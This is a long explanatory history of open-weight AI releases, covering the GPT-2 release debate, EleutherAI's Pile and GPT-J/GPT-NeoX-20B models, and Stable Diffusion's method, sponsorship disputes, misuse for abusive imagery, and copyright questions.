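Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) argued that, even without detectors, wide access to GPT-2 would teach the public to be sceptical. Zhang reasoned that deception, unlike physical weapons, works best on people who do not expect it. Stalin's censors could erase rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later let anyone alter photographs, but it did limited damage because everyone knew about it. The comparison fits fake news better than spam or abuse, which can do harm through volume even when nobody is fooled.

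Because copying takes time, OpenAI argued that a delay could limit who made the first copies and give others a chance to prepare. It never claimed it could prevent copies altogether. Howard accepted this argument and compared it to computer security, where people who find a flaw normally warn those affected before publishing the details, but was undecided in the end. Zhang also allowed for a short delay if OpenAI would commit to a release date. The two sides were therefore closer on timing than their argument over the principle suggested. They disagreed more sharply about who should have access in the meantime. Many researchers thought their field should investigate the model's risks, and resented having to wait with the general public while OpenAI chose its partners.

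The argument that persuaded Leahy is harder to test against events, because it does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. If a habit of caution matters for later, more powerful models, it is worth keeping even when a particular delay achieves little. Critics could reply that a false alarm makes people less likely to trust a later warning. In 2019, most of the groups that could have published a copy waited, but this was not enough, because a single release makes everyone else's restraint pointless. The length of a delay therefore depends on the least cautious group able to make a copy, and an early release becomes more likely as more groups are able to make one.

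### The full release and after

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The Brown copy had been public for only eleven weeks, so there had been little time for misuse of a model this size to be discovered.

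Some of the partners' findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The small difference was one reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model. It also said it was keeping to its original plan despite the larger models released since August, but an employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

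Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI now described the fears about GPT-2 as overblown and attributed them partly to a belief among its staff that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the staged release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. The cost of copying has also fallen. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of a GPT-2-class model at around $20, a price that fits the smallest version.

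From 2020 on, OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private instead of releasing them in stages. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and cut off access. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and training it took far more computing power than Google had lent to any of the students. Leahy helped found EleutherAI in the summer of 2020 to build an open equivalent.

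## EleutherAI: GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, 2020–2022

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI had recently described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted to build a version that anyone could download. The group never built a model of that size, but by early 2022 it had published a large training dataset and four main models. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time the largest language model that was free for anyone to download.

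Leahy still had access to Google's free TPUs from his work on GPT-2. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the founders did not expect to get far, but the pandemic had left them with little else to do. They first called the server LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty.

Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five participants. Anyone could join the server and read almost every discussion, and there was no formal membership. A member with an idea would usually run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers and ask to use the group's donated chips.

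### The Pile

Replicating GPT-3 required training text as well as chips. OpenAI had released none of the model's training data and few details about it. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of web text, which the Brown students had recreated, amounted to roughly 10 billion tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion. According to CoreWeave, a cloud company that later lent EleutherAI GPUs, no public dataset of the right size and quality existed. The obvious source of more text was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2008, but much of its text was poor.

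The volunteers therefore built their own dataset, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. Laurence Golding, a web developer, had found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data. The dataset contains 825 GiB (886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources, including 14 new datasets (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021).

EleutherAI wanted the Pile to include varied sources because earlier work suggested that a large model can learn a new subject from fairly little text about it. Many smaller collections of good text might therefore teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary web pages. EleutherAI also repeated the sources it considered better, so one full pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

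| Source | Size (GiB) | Times included per pass | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Scientific preprints | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
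| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| The other 14 sources | 135 | 1.5–2.5 | 21.2% |

To test the idea, Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile was better than the other two at predicting text from all 22 of the Pile's sources. This is not surprising, since it was trained on the same kinds of text, but it also did better on separate tests.

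Books3 was a collection of published books taken from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues included it because books help a model learn to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. They did not have the publishers' permission. In June 2025 EleutherAI released a successor to the Pile, the Common Pile, made of openly licensed text.

Companies used the Pile too. AI21 Labs, which had held back its larger models in 2019, trained Jurassic-1 on it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, reports this, citing Jurassic-1's developers. AI21 kept Jurassic-1's weights private and offered access through its own servers.

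### GPT-Neo

The group's first training code relied on Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure Google library for splitting a model across many TPUs, and members hated working with it. They used it to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the Pile. They saw these as practice for a far larger model and left the weights on their hard drives for months.

EleutherAI released the GPT-Neo models on 21 March 2021, and the response surprised the group. Users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times by July, although OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored higher than the larger GPT-Neo on all four tests in the table below.

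### GPT-J-6B

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki trained the next model, GPT-J-6B, on the group's spare TPUs. Komatsuzaki proposed and planned the project and chose the model's dimensions. Wang wrote the code in JAX, a newer Google library, and ran the experiments. They released the model in June 2021 under a licence that permits commercial use.

EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the documentation published with the weights, gives 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion training tokens. The rule from the first section then gives the training compute:

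6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.46 × 10²² FLOP

The documentation rounds this to 1.5 × 10²². GPT-J used nearly four times as much compute as Grover, the 2019 fake-news model, and about a fifth more than OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The full GPT-3 used 21 times as much as GPT-J.

Komatsuzaki wrote in a blog post about the release that training took roughly five weeks on a TPU v3-256, a 256-core pod that Google lent through the TPU Research Cloud. The pod processed 151,000 tokens a second, a rate at which 402 billion tokens would take 31 days. It ran at about 40% of its theoretical peak, the same fraction as the H100 in the first section's example. That H100 would need about 10,000 hours for the same training and would cost around $30,000 to rent.

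#### Attention and feed-forward in parallel

Part of GPT-J's speed came from a change to the calculation inside each layer. A layer of a GPT-style model has two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers that represents the token. If x is that list at the start of a layer, GPT-3 computes the two parts one after the other:

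y = x + attention(x)

output = y + feed-forward(y)

GPT-J gives both parts the same input and adds up the results:

output = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x)

(Both models also rescale the numbers before each part, which these formulas leave out.)

The change saves time because the chips combine their results less often. Several chips share the weights of each part, so each chip computes only a portion of that part's result, and the chips must add their portions together before the next part can start. In GPT-3's arrangement this happens twice per layer, and twice more when the training program works backwards to calculate corrections. In GPT-J's arrangement, each chip first adds its own portions of the attention and feed-forward results, so the chips need to combine results only once per layer in each direction.

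Black and colleagues report that running the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel raised the number of tokens processed per second by 15%. The feed-forward part then cannot use the attention output until the next layer, but in early training the model's error fell at a similar rate whether the two parts ran in parallel or in sequence.

Wang and Komatsuzaki also divided attention into fewer, wider units than GPT-3 has, which sped up training with little loss of quality. GPT-J has more than twice as many parameters as the larger GPT-Neo model, but it trained on slightly more tokens per second on the same hardware. To keep track of word order, they used rotary embeddings, which rotate some of a token's numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far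 apart they are. Komatsuzaki credits rotary embeddings with a slight gain in performance.

#### GPT-J's scores

| Test | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 62.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 56.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
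| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

GPT-J's average is 0.65 percentage points below GPT-3 6.7B's. OpenAI measured the GPT-3 scores and EleutherAI measured the others, so a gap this small means little. EleutherAI also ran its tests on Curie, a model OpenAI sold access to, which was probably GPT-3 6.7B. Curie's scores were within about 1.1 points of OpenAI's published figures. Some test questions may have been in the training data of all these models, which would inflate their scores.

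GPT-J was a base model and often wrote nonsense. When Komatsuzaki gave it the start of a list of fun facts about geese, it wrote that geese are the biggest birds of prey in the world and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour. EleutherAI warned users in the documentation never to rely on it for accurate facts. But outsiders now had the weights of a model about as good as one OpenAI was charging for.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

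The group still wanted to match the full GPT-3 and was counting on GPUs from CoreWeave to do it. Stella Biderman, who later became one of EleutherAI's leaders, announced the arrangement the day after the Pile came out. CoreWeave would provide enough GPUs to train a model on GPT-3's scale, and neither side would pay the other. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to make a compressed version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights, the last two of which it had planned to do anyway. Biderman told members that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break the monopoly of Microsoft, which had an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

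The volunteers wrote new training code, GPT-NeoX, using software from Nvidia and Microsoft. By July 2021 the code could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, but a global chip shortage had delayed the hardware. When CoreWeave's cluster was nearly ready, the team spent two weeks getting the fast links between its machines to work properly, according to EleutherAI's second history, which covers the period to the end of 2022.

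They then started training without setting aside enough disk space. They wanted to keep every checkpoint for later study, so someone had to move old files to other storage by hand before the disk filled up. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed. They had also left the run's progress charts public to see who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first person who did was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

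#### Ninety-six GPUs

The cluster had twelve servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 20-billion-parameter model takes 320 gigabytes, which is all the memory of one server. Black and colleagues put a copy of the model on each server, split across its eight GPUs, and gave each copy different text. This kept the GPUs that communicated most in the same machine. They also split the training program's records of past corrections across the servers, which freed some memory for intermediate results.

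Each GPU sustained 1.17 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, all 96 GPUs would have had to run continuously for about 320 days to match the compute used for the full GPT-3, so training an equivalent model on this cluster was hardly practical.

The team could not afford to try different settings at full size either, so they relied on the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, between OpenAI's values for a smaller and a larger model. Black and colleagues thought their settings were almost certainly not the best possible.

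EleutherAI had planned to finish training GPT-NeoX-20B by the end of 2021, after one pass through the Pile. But the model was still getting better at predicting text it had not seen, so they continued into a second pass and stopped in late January 2022. EleutherAI's history gives the total as 400 billion tokens, while the number of training steps in the paper implies about 470 billion. The lower figure works out to 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommended a few months later, which EleutherAI had reached by accident. Depending on which total is right, the run took 4.8 or 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, three to four times as much as GPT-J.

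#### Release and results

EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February and released the weights a week later, describing the delay as a thank-you to the donors of computing power. During that week people could use the model through GooseAI, a paid service run by CoreWeave and Anlatan, the company behind a story-writing program. CoreWeave (2022) advertised the service in its own announcement of the model. The arrangement gave CoreWeave a product, a week's head start and publicity for its GPUs.

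In its announcement, EleutherAI said that GPT-NeoX-20B did slightly worse on standard language tests than a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The team then found that a bug in the code for merging the saved parts of the model had lowered its scores. Without the bug, GPT-NeoX-20B beat Meta's model on 22 of 32 tests, lost on four and tied within the margin of error on six. It was better at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains more mathematics. It did markedly worse on HellaSwag, and Black and colleagues could not explain why.

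The full GPT-3 remained ahead. In the announcement's figures, which the bug may have affected, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.0% on LAMBADA, compared with 75.2% for the largest model OpenAI offered. On a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, the scores were 29.0% and 33.4%, so neither was far above guessing. EleutherAI also found that scoring a model by the answer text it gave the highest probability, rather than the answer letter, raised accuracy on this test by about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

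In a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman said that three EleutherAI models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when released. Phang and colleagues make a narrower, more accurate claim. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were the largest only among English models of GPT's type, because Google had published T5, an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, in 2019. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public English language model of any type.

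GPT-NeoX-20B needs at least 40 gigabytes of memory to run, which limited who could use it. Users needed two high-end gaming cards or one expensive workstation card, and fine-tuning took much more memory. EleutherAI also offered the intermediate checkpoints, which had been troublesome to store, to anyone who asked, but it had received no serious requests for them by the time of the second history.

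### The safety case for release, and the objections

In 2019 a safety researcher had persuaded Leahy to keep a copy of GPT-2 private. Two years later, EleutherAI's founders argued that releasing a more capable model would help make AI safer. EleutherAI published the argument as *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

The founders' main argument was that some safety research requires the weights. Outsiders who can only send text to a company's servers cannot examine how a model works inside. Small models are a poor substitute, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large ones. GPT-3 had been in use for about a year without causing a catastrophe. The founders concluded that models of its size were safe enough to study, and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

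The founders also thought that secrecy would achieve little. They believed OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that enlarging a known design was enough. Several well-funded groups had since built similar models. The founders expected the most dangerous 1% of users to cause more than 99% of the harm, and assumed that these users, unlike academics, could get such a model anyway. Leahy had likewise told VentureBeat that convincing machine-written text would keep getting cheaper whatever EleutherAI did, but that a release could help researchers with few resources.

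Black and colleagues added that the companies arguing against release were not offering to give up their own models. They considered companies and governments far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. They also cited seven works made possible by earlier releases, on the limits and ethics of such models. Researchers have since used GPT-J and Pythia, a later EleutherAI family, for many more such works, so the claim that releasing models enables research has held up well.

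The claims about harm are weaker. Both 99% figures are guesses, and they leave out people such as spammers, who might misuse a free model but would never train one. The founders wrote that if volunteers with donated chips could build a GPT-3 equivalent, almost anyone could. But after 19 months, with help from Google and CoreWeave, the volunteers had only built a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, but during that time OpenAI could monitor its users and cut them off, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

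The founders said they would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and they gave no rule for models between those sizes.

Some people in AI safety also objected to the group itself, warning that an open collective would be hard to control. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that EleutherAI could not check every public discussion for dangerous ideas as carefully as it checked its major releases. Critics also argued that the group intensified competition in AI by giving new companies a place to recruit. EleutherAI's members replied that their models were too far behind the most advanced ones to speed up progress at the frontier much.

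In March 2022 Leahy and Black launched Conjecture, a London AI safety company with a much stricter publication policy than EleutherAI's. It kept its research private by default and would decide case by case whether to publish models. Leahy denied that he had changed his mind, saying that EleutherAI had never meant to release everything and had held back some discoveries. In June 2023 he was the guest on *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, a Clearer Thinking podcast episode about the risk of human extinction. He later called for a worldwide moratorium on training frontier models, according to *Connor Leahy*, an online profile by PrometheusRoot.

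Someone can consistently support both the release of GPT-J, which was well behind the frontier, and a moratorium on frontier training. But the 2021 argument also included the claim that "there is very little one can do" to stop well-funded groups from building such models. That claim is harder to reconcile with a moratorium, which makes sense only if governments can stop those groups.

### From volunteers to paid staff

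After GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI became so quiet that members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Leahy and Black had left for Conjecture, and Wang and Gao joined OpenAI. Stability AI, a London start-up, hired most of the members with text-to-image experience. Others were busy with BigScience, the large collaboration behind BLOOM. With less happening on the server, the remaining members had less reason to work there, and more of them took their projects elsewhere.

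Relying on unpaid work had always been a weakness for EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who joined a project enthusiastically, then lost interest or delivered their part late. Leahy complained that it is hard to get people to do boring work without paying them, and training a large model involves a lot of boring work. Biderman saw another problem in teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

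EleutherAI also had less need to build the largest public model. By its own count, five public models were larger than GPT-NeoX-20B at the end of 2022 and two were the same size. The largest was as big as GPT-3. The group had started training models because researchers had no other way to get them. Now that others were publishing larger ones, its members could concentrate on studying how models work and how they change during training.

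Biderman turned down offers from companies and spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit institute. She moved her research project onto the server to attract people back, and helped contributors find funding for part-time work. Stability AI, which had hired many of the volunteers, gave important support. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced the institute, funded by donations and grants, and said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Biderman ran it with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and Leahy joined the board.

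In late 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, who still work mainly on the public Discord server. One of their projects is to develop safeguards that keep working after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model.

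## Stable Diffusion: a university method trained on a company's cluster

Stability AI, the London start-up that hired many of EleutherAI's volunteers, also supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The method came mainly from Björn Ommer's research group, which moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich in 2021. The training pictures came from lists compiled by LAION, a German non-profit run by volunteers. After the public release on 22 August 2022, anyone with a good gaming graphics card could generate images at home, whereas OpenAI's better-known DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers.

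### Latent diffusion, step by step

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the network estimates that noise. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of dozens or hundreds of steps.

Early diffusion models processed every pixel at every step, and the best took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues pointed out that much of this computing goes into detail people hardly notice. In LMU Munich's *Structures in the fog* (2023), Ommer gives the example of a meadow, where viewers care that the grass is in the right place but not which way each blade points. The group therefore compressed the images first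 and ran diffusion on the compressed versions.

The compression uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a picture. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions that look like the original. A third network, trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures, discourages blur. Developers can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many diffusion models.

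In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

The latent is 48 times smaller. The diffusion network, a version of the U-Net that Freiburg researchers had designed for microscope images, works only on latents. If z is the noisy latent, t the noise level and ε the noise that the program added, training minimizes the average of

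‖ε − network(z, t)‖²

which is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate. After the last step of generation, the decoder runs once to produce the finished picture.

A separate network turns the prompt into a list of numbers for each token. Several layers of the U-Net then compare every point of the latent with every token and add information to that point from the tokens that match it best. This is attention, as in GPT-J, but between a picture and a text.

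A further trick makes the result follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

estimate = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

When s = 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Rombach and colleagues used s = 1.5 in their tests, and the sample code for Stable Diffusion uses s = 7.5.

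### What the compression saved

The fairest comparison is with OpenAI's ADM, a diffusion model that works on pixels. Both models generate pictures in the 1,000 ImageNet categories at 256 × 256 pixels. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

| | ADM (pixels) | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 916 V100-days | 271 V100-days |
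| FID, no guidance | 10.94 | 10.56 |
| FID, with guidance | 4.59 | 3.60 |
| Pictures per second on one A100, no guidance | 0.12 | 0.7 |

The latent model matched ADM with less than a third of the compute and generated pictures about six times as fast. The latent model's autoencoder took another 29 V100-days, and ADM's form of guidance took another 46. These latents contained one-sixteenth as many numbers as the pictures, so compute fell by a much smaller factor than the amount of data.

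Rombach and colleagues trained nearly all their models on a single A100, the V100's successor. They counted one A100-day as 2.2 V100-days, so the ImageNet model took about 123 days to train. At $4 an hour, renting the GPU for that long would have cost around $12,000.

The group compared models that shrank each side of the picture by different factors, keeping the number of training steps the same and the number of weights similar. Factors between 4 and 16 worked well. Training was slow with a factor of 1 or 2, and with a factor of 32 the autoencoder threw away too much information and quality soon stopped improving.

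The paper also included a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion weights. With guidance, it had an FID of 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs, close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, an OpenAI model with 6 billion weights. German public funds supported the work, and the group released its code and weights. A university group already had an open text-to-image model in 2021, but had trained it at low resolution and on far less data than Stable Diffusion would use.

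### LAION's pictures and Stability's GPUs

LAION's volunteers, led by the Hamburg schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, collected captions and links to the pictures they described from Common Crawl. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares images with text, to keep only the pairs that matched. Their first large dataset had 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B, published in 2022, had 5.85 billion. LAION distributed links and captions, so developers had to download the pictures themselves.

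Robin Rombach, a doctoral student in Ommer's group, and Patrick Esser led the new project. Esser, who had helped develop the original method, worked at Runway, a New York company that makes video-editing tools. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits support from LAION and from EleutherAI, whose volunteers had built earlier image generators such as VQGAN-CLIP.

Rombach and Esser replaced the text network of the 2021 model with CLIP's, which they left unchanged during training. They trained first on 256 × 256 pictures with English captions, then on larger ones. For the later stages they chose pictures that a program expected people to find attractive and that probably had no watermark. By the step counts and batch size in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the version released to the public had processed about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats. (CompVis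 is the name of Ommer's group.)

According to the model card, training used 150,000 GPU-hours on A100s in Amazon's cloud, which would have taken 24 days on the run's 256 GPUs. That was about 50 times the computing time of the ImageNet model, but the 256 GPUs were only about 6% of the 4,000-GPU cluster that Stability advertised.

Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, put the market price of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives about $300,000 and also cites Mostaque. The two figures may assume different hourly rates, since the same number of hours would cost $600,000 at $4 each and $300,000 at $2. Clark reports that the start-up Mosaic worked out how to train such a model for $160,000 a few months later, and for under $50,000 by May 2023.

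### A sponsor with its own plans

Stability trained Stable Diffusion on its own cluster, tested it with more than 10,000 users, announced the release and sold access through its website, DreamStudio. It also hired Rombach and several colleagues. By contrast, Nvidia gave GPUs to Oxford's VGG group, which ran the training and published the result itself. Google lent TPUs to the students who copied GPT-2 and asked mainly for feedback and some discretion in return.

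Stability gained far more than it spent on the run, raising $101 million in October 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in this "seed" round, a stage at which the median technology start-up is worth $12 million. The arrangement gave the university group computing power that a normal research grant could hardly have covered, but it also attached Stability's name and interests to the model from the start.

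The developers released the weights under a licence adapted from BLOOM's. It permits commercial use and redistribution but forbids a list of harmful uses. People who had downloaded the model did not need Stability's permission to keep using it.

### Who made Stable Diffusion?

The disagreement over ownership became public in October 2022, when Runway uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Stability had been delaying this version, citing pressure from regulators and the public to prevent illegal uses. It asked Hugging Face to remove the upload. A Hugging Face employee, posting as julien-c in *Legal issue(s)*, wrote that Stability had called it a leak of its intellectual property.

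Stability had made its request as the model's owner. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for its "compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability then withdrew the request.

The licence let anyone who had the model modify it and publish the new version, which supported Runway's case. The licence terms don't show whether Runway had privately promised to wait. As with GPT-2, a single group's release ended the delay.

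The university's account gives Stability a smaller part than Fortune's, which calls the company the driving force behind the model. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer says the extra computing power and training examples turned "our AI model" into one of the most powerful of its kind. In 2024 Ommer was nominated for the German president's innovation prize for taking Stable Diffusion from development to practice, according to MCML's *Björn Ommer Nominated for Deutscher Zukunftspreis* (2024).

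The model card names only Rombach and Esser as developers, which seems the best guide to who built the released model. The method has five authors, four from Ommer's group and Esser from Runway. Stability contributed money, chips and publicity, without which the 2021 model would probably have remained a research tool for longer. None of the three accounts covers LAION in much detail, although the project depended on its data.

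### Black Forest Labs

Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz left Stability in March 2024, shortly before Mostaque resigned, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Made by Stable Diffusion Inventors* (2024). They founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg with Esser and others, so every author of the latent diffusion paper except Ommer is a founder.

Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024 with $31 million from investors and a 12-billion-parameter image model, FLUX.1, in three versions (Black Forest Labs, 2024). It sold access to the best version without releasing the weights. Anyone could download the second for non-commercial use and the third for any use. FLUX.1 uses rotary embeddings and parallel attention layers, as EleutherAI's GPT-J had.

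Investors valued Black Forest Labs at $3.25 billion by the end of 2025, according to *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, an article from GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency. The company still publishes some weights. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein, announced in October 2026, can run on gaming cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. In June 2026, Rombach urged leaders at the G7 summit to make open and responsible development the norm, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). But the models belong to the company, and it decides which of them to release.

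### Styles, sketches and small files

The version in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, and users soon reduced this. An anonymous programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 built a free interface that runs in a browser on the user's own machine, so people could use the model without writing code.

One popular feature generates a new image from a prompt and an existing picture, such as a rough sketch. The program encodes the picture as a latent, adds noise to it, and then removes the noise guided by the prompt. The less noise it adds, the more of the picture survives. Willison had been unable to get an exact composition from DALL-E with words alone, but he found that this method kept the layout while changing everything else.

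With DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in August 2022, users could also fine-tune the model on a few photographs of a person, pet or object so that it could generate new images of that subject. But fine-tuning all the weights produces another file of several gigabytes for each subject.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made the files much smaller. Microsoft researchers had devised it in 2021 for language models. It leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, whose product is added to them:

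new weights = W + B × A

Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. If B has 768 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 768 columns, together they have 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. A hobbyist can train tables like A and B on one gaming graphics card and share them as a file of a few megabytes to a few hundred megabytes. Other users load the file on top of the same base model and can combine several files, such as one for a character and one for a drawing style.

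Thousands of people shared such files on websites like Civitai. Their contribution differed from EleutherAI's in that hardly any of them could have trained the base model, but together they added far more styles and subjects to it than its developers had planned for.

Some of the styles belonged to living artists, such as Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator whose name users often added to their prompts. With version 2, in November 2022, Stability made it harder to imitate named artists or depict celebrities, and removed sexual images from the training data. Mostaque said the first two changes came from the way the new version processes text, since Stability had not removed the artists' work (Fortune, 2022). Many users who disliked the changes stayed with version 1.5. Runway deleted its copy in 2024, but others had already made their own.

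### Sexual images without consent

Rombach and colleagues had warned in 2021 that cheaper image generation would also make it easier to produce deepfakes, which disproportionately harm women. The release came with a filter for unwanted images, and the model card listed impersonation and non-consensual sexual content among the forbidden uses. But the filter was a separate program that anyone running the model on their own computer could switch off, and the licence gave victims little help against anonymous users.

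Fine-tuning made this worse, because the methods that teach a model to draw someone's dog can also teach it to draw a classmate or colleague from photographs. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney ran on their companies' servers and blocked many sexual prompts, but people who ran Stable Diffusion at home faced no such check.

Offenders also used open models to make images of child sexual abuse. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged almost 3,000 of them criminal under UK law. Some showed real victims of past abuse.

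Two months later David Thiel, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained links to abuse material. He compared the dataset with databases of known abuse images, using digital fingerprints so that nobody had to view the pictures, and searched for similar entries. He found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organizations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless their developers had added safeguards.

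The abuse images made up less than one in a million entries in the dataset, and Thiel did not claim that they explained what the model could produce. A model that has learned from legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to combine the two, so removing known abuse images, though necessary for the victims' sake, does not make a model safe. Stability tried to go further with version 2 by keeping all sexual content out of training, but users can put some of it back by fine-tuning.

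LAION withdrew its datasets at once. It then checked them against lists from child-protection organizations, removed 2,236 links, and published the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. New developers could use this version, but it did not change the models that people had already downloaded.

Ommer argues in LMU Munich's portrait that if developers keep image generators secret to prevent pornography and fake news, only a handful of technology companies will be able to do the research. That is a good reason to give researchers access to weights, but a weaker reason to release a model to everyone before filtering its training data. The developers could have filtered the data in 2022 and still released the model openly.

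### The copyright suits

LAION had not asked photographers or artists for permission. The legal disputes are about copying pictures to train a model and distributing weights that may contain copies of them.

Stable Diffusion's model file is about 4 gigabytes, and the English part of LAION-5B has over 2 billion pictures, which leaves less than 2 bytes for each. A single uncompressed pixel takes 3 bytes. The file cannot hold all the pictures, but it can hold a few. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images from the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training pictures and found about 100 near-copies. CompVis had already acknowledged in the model card that the model memorized some duplicated pictures.

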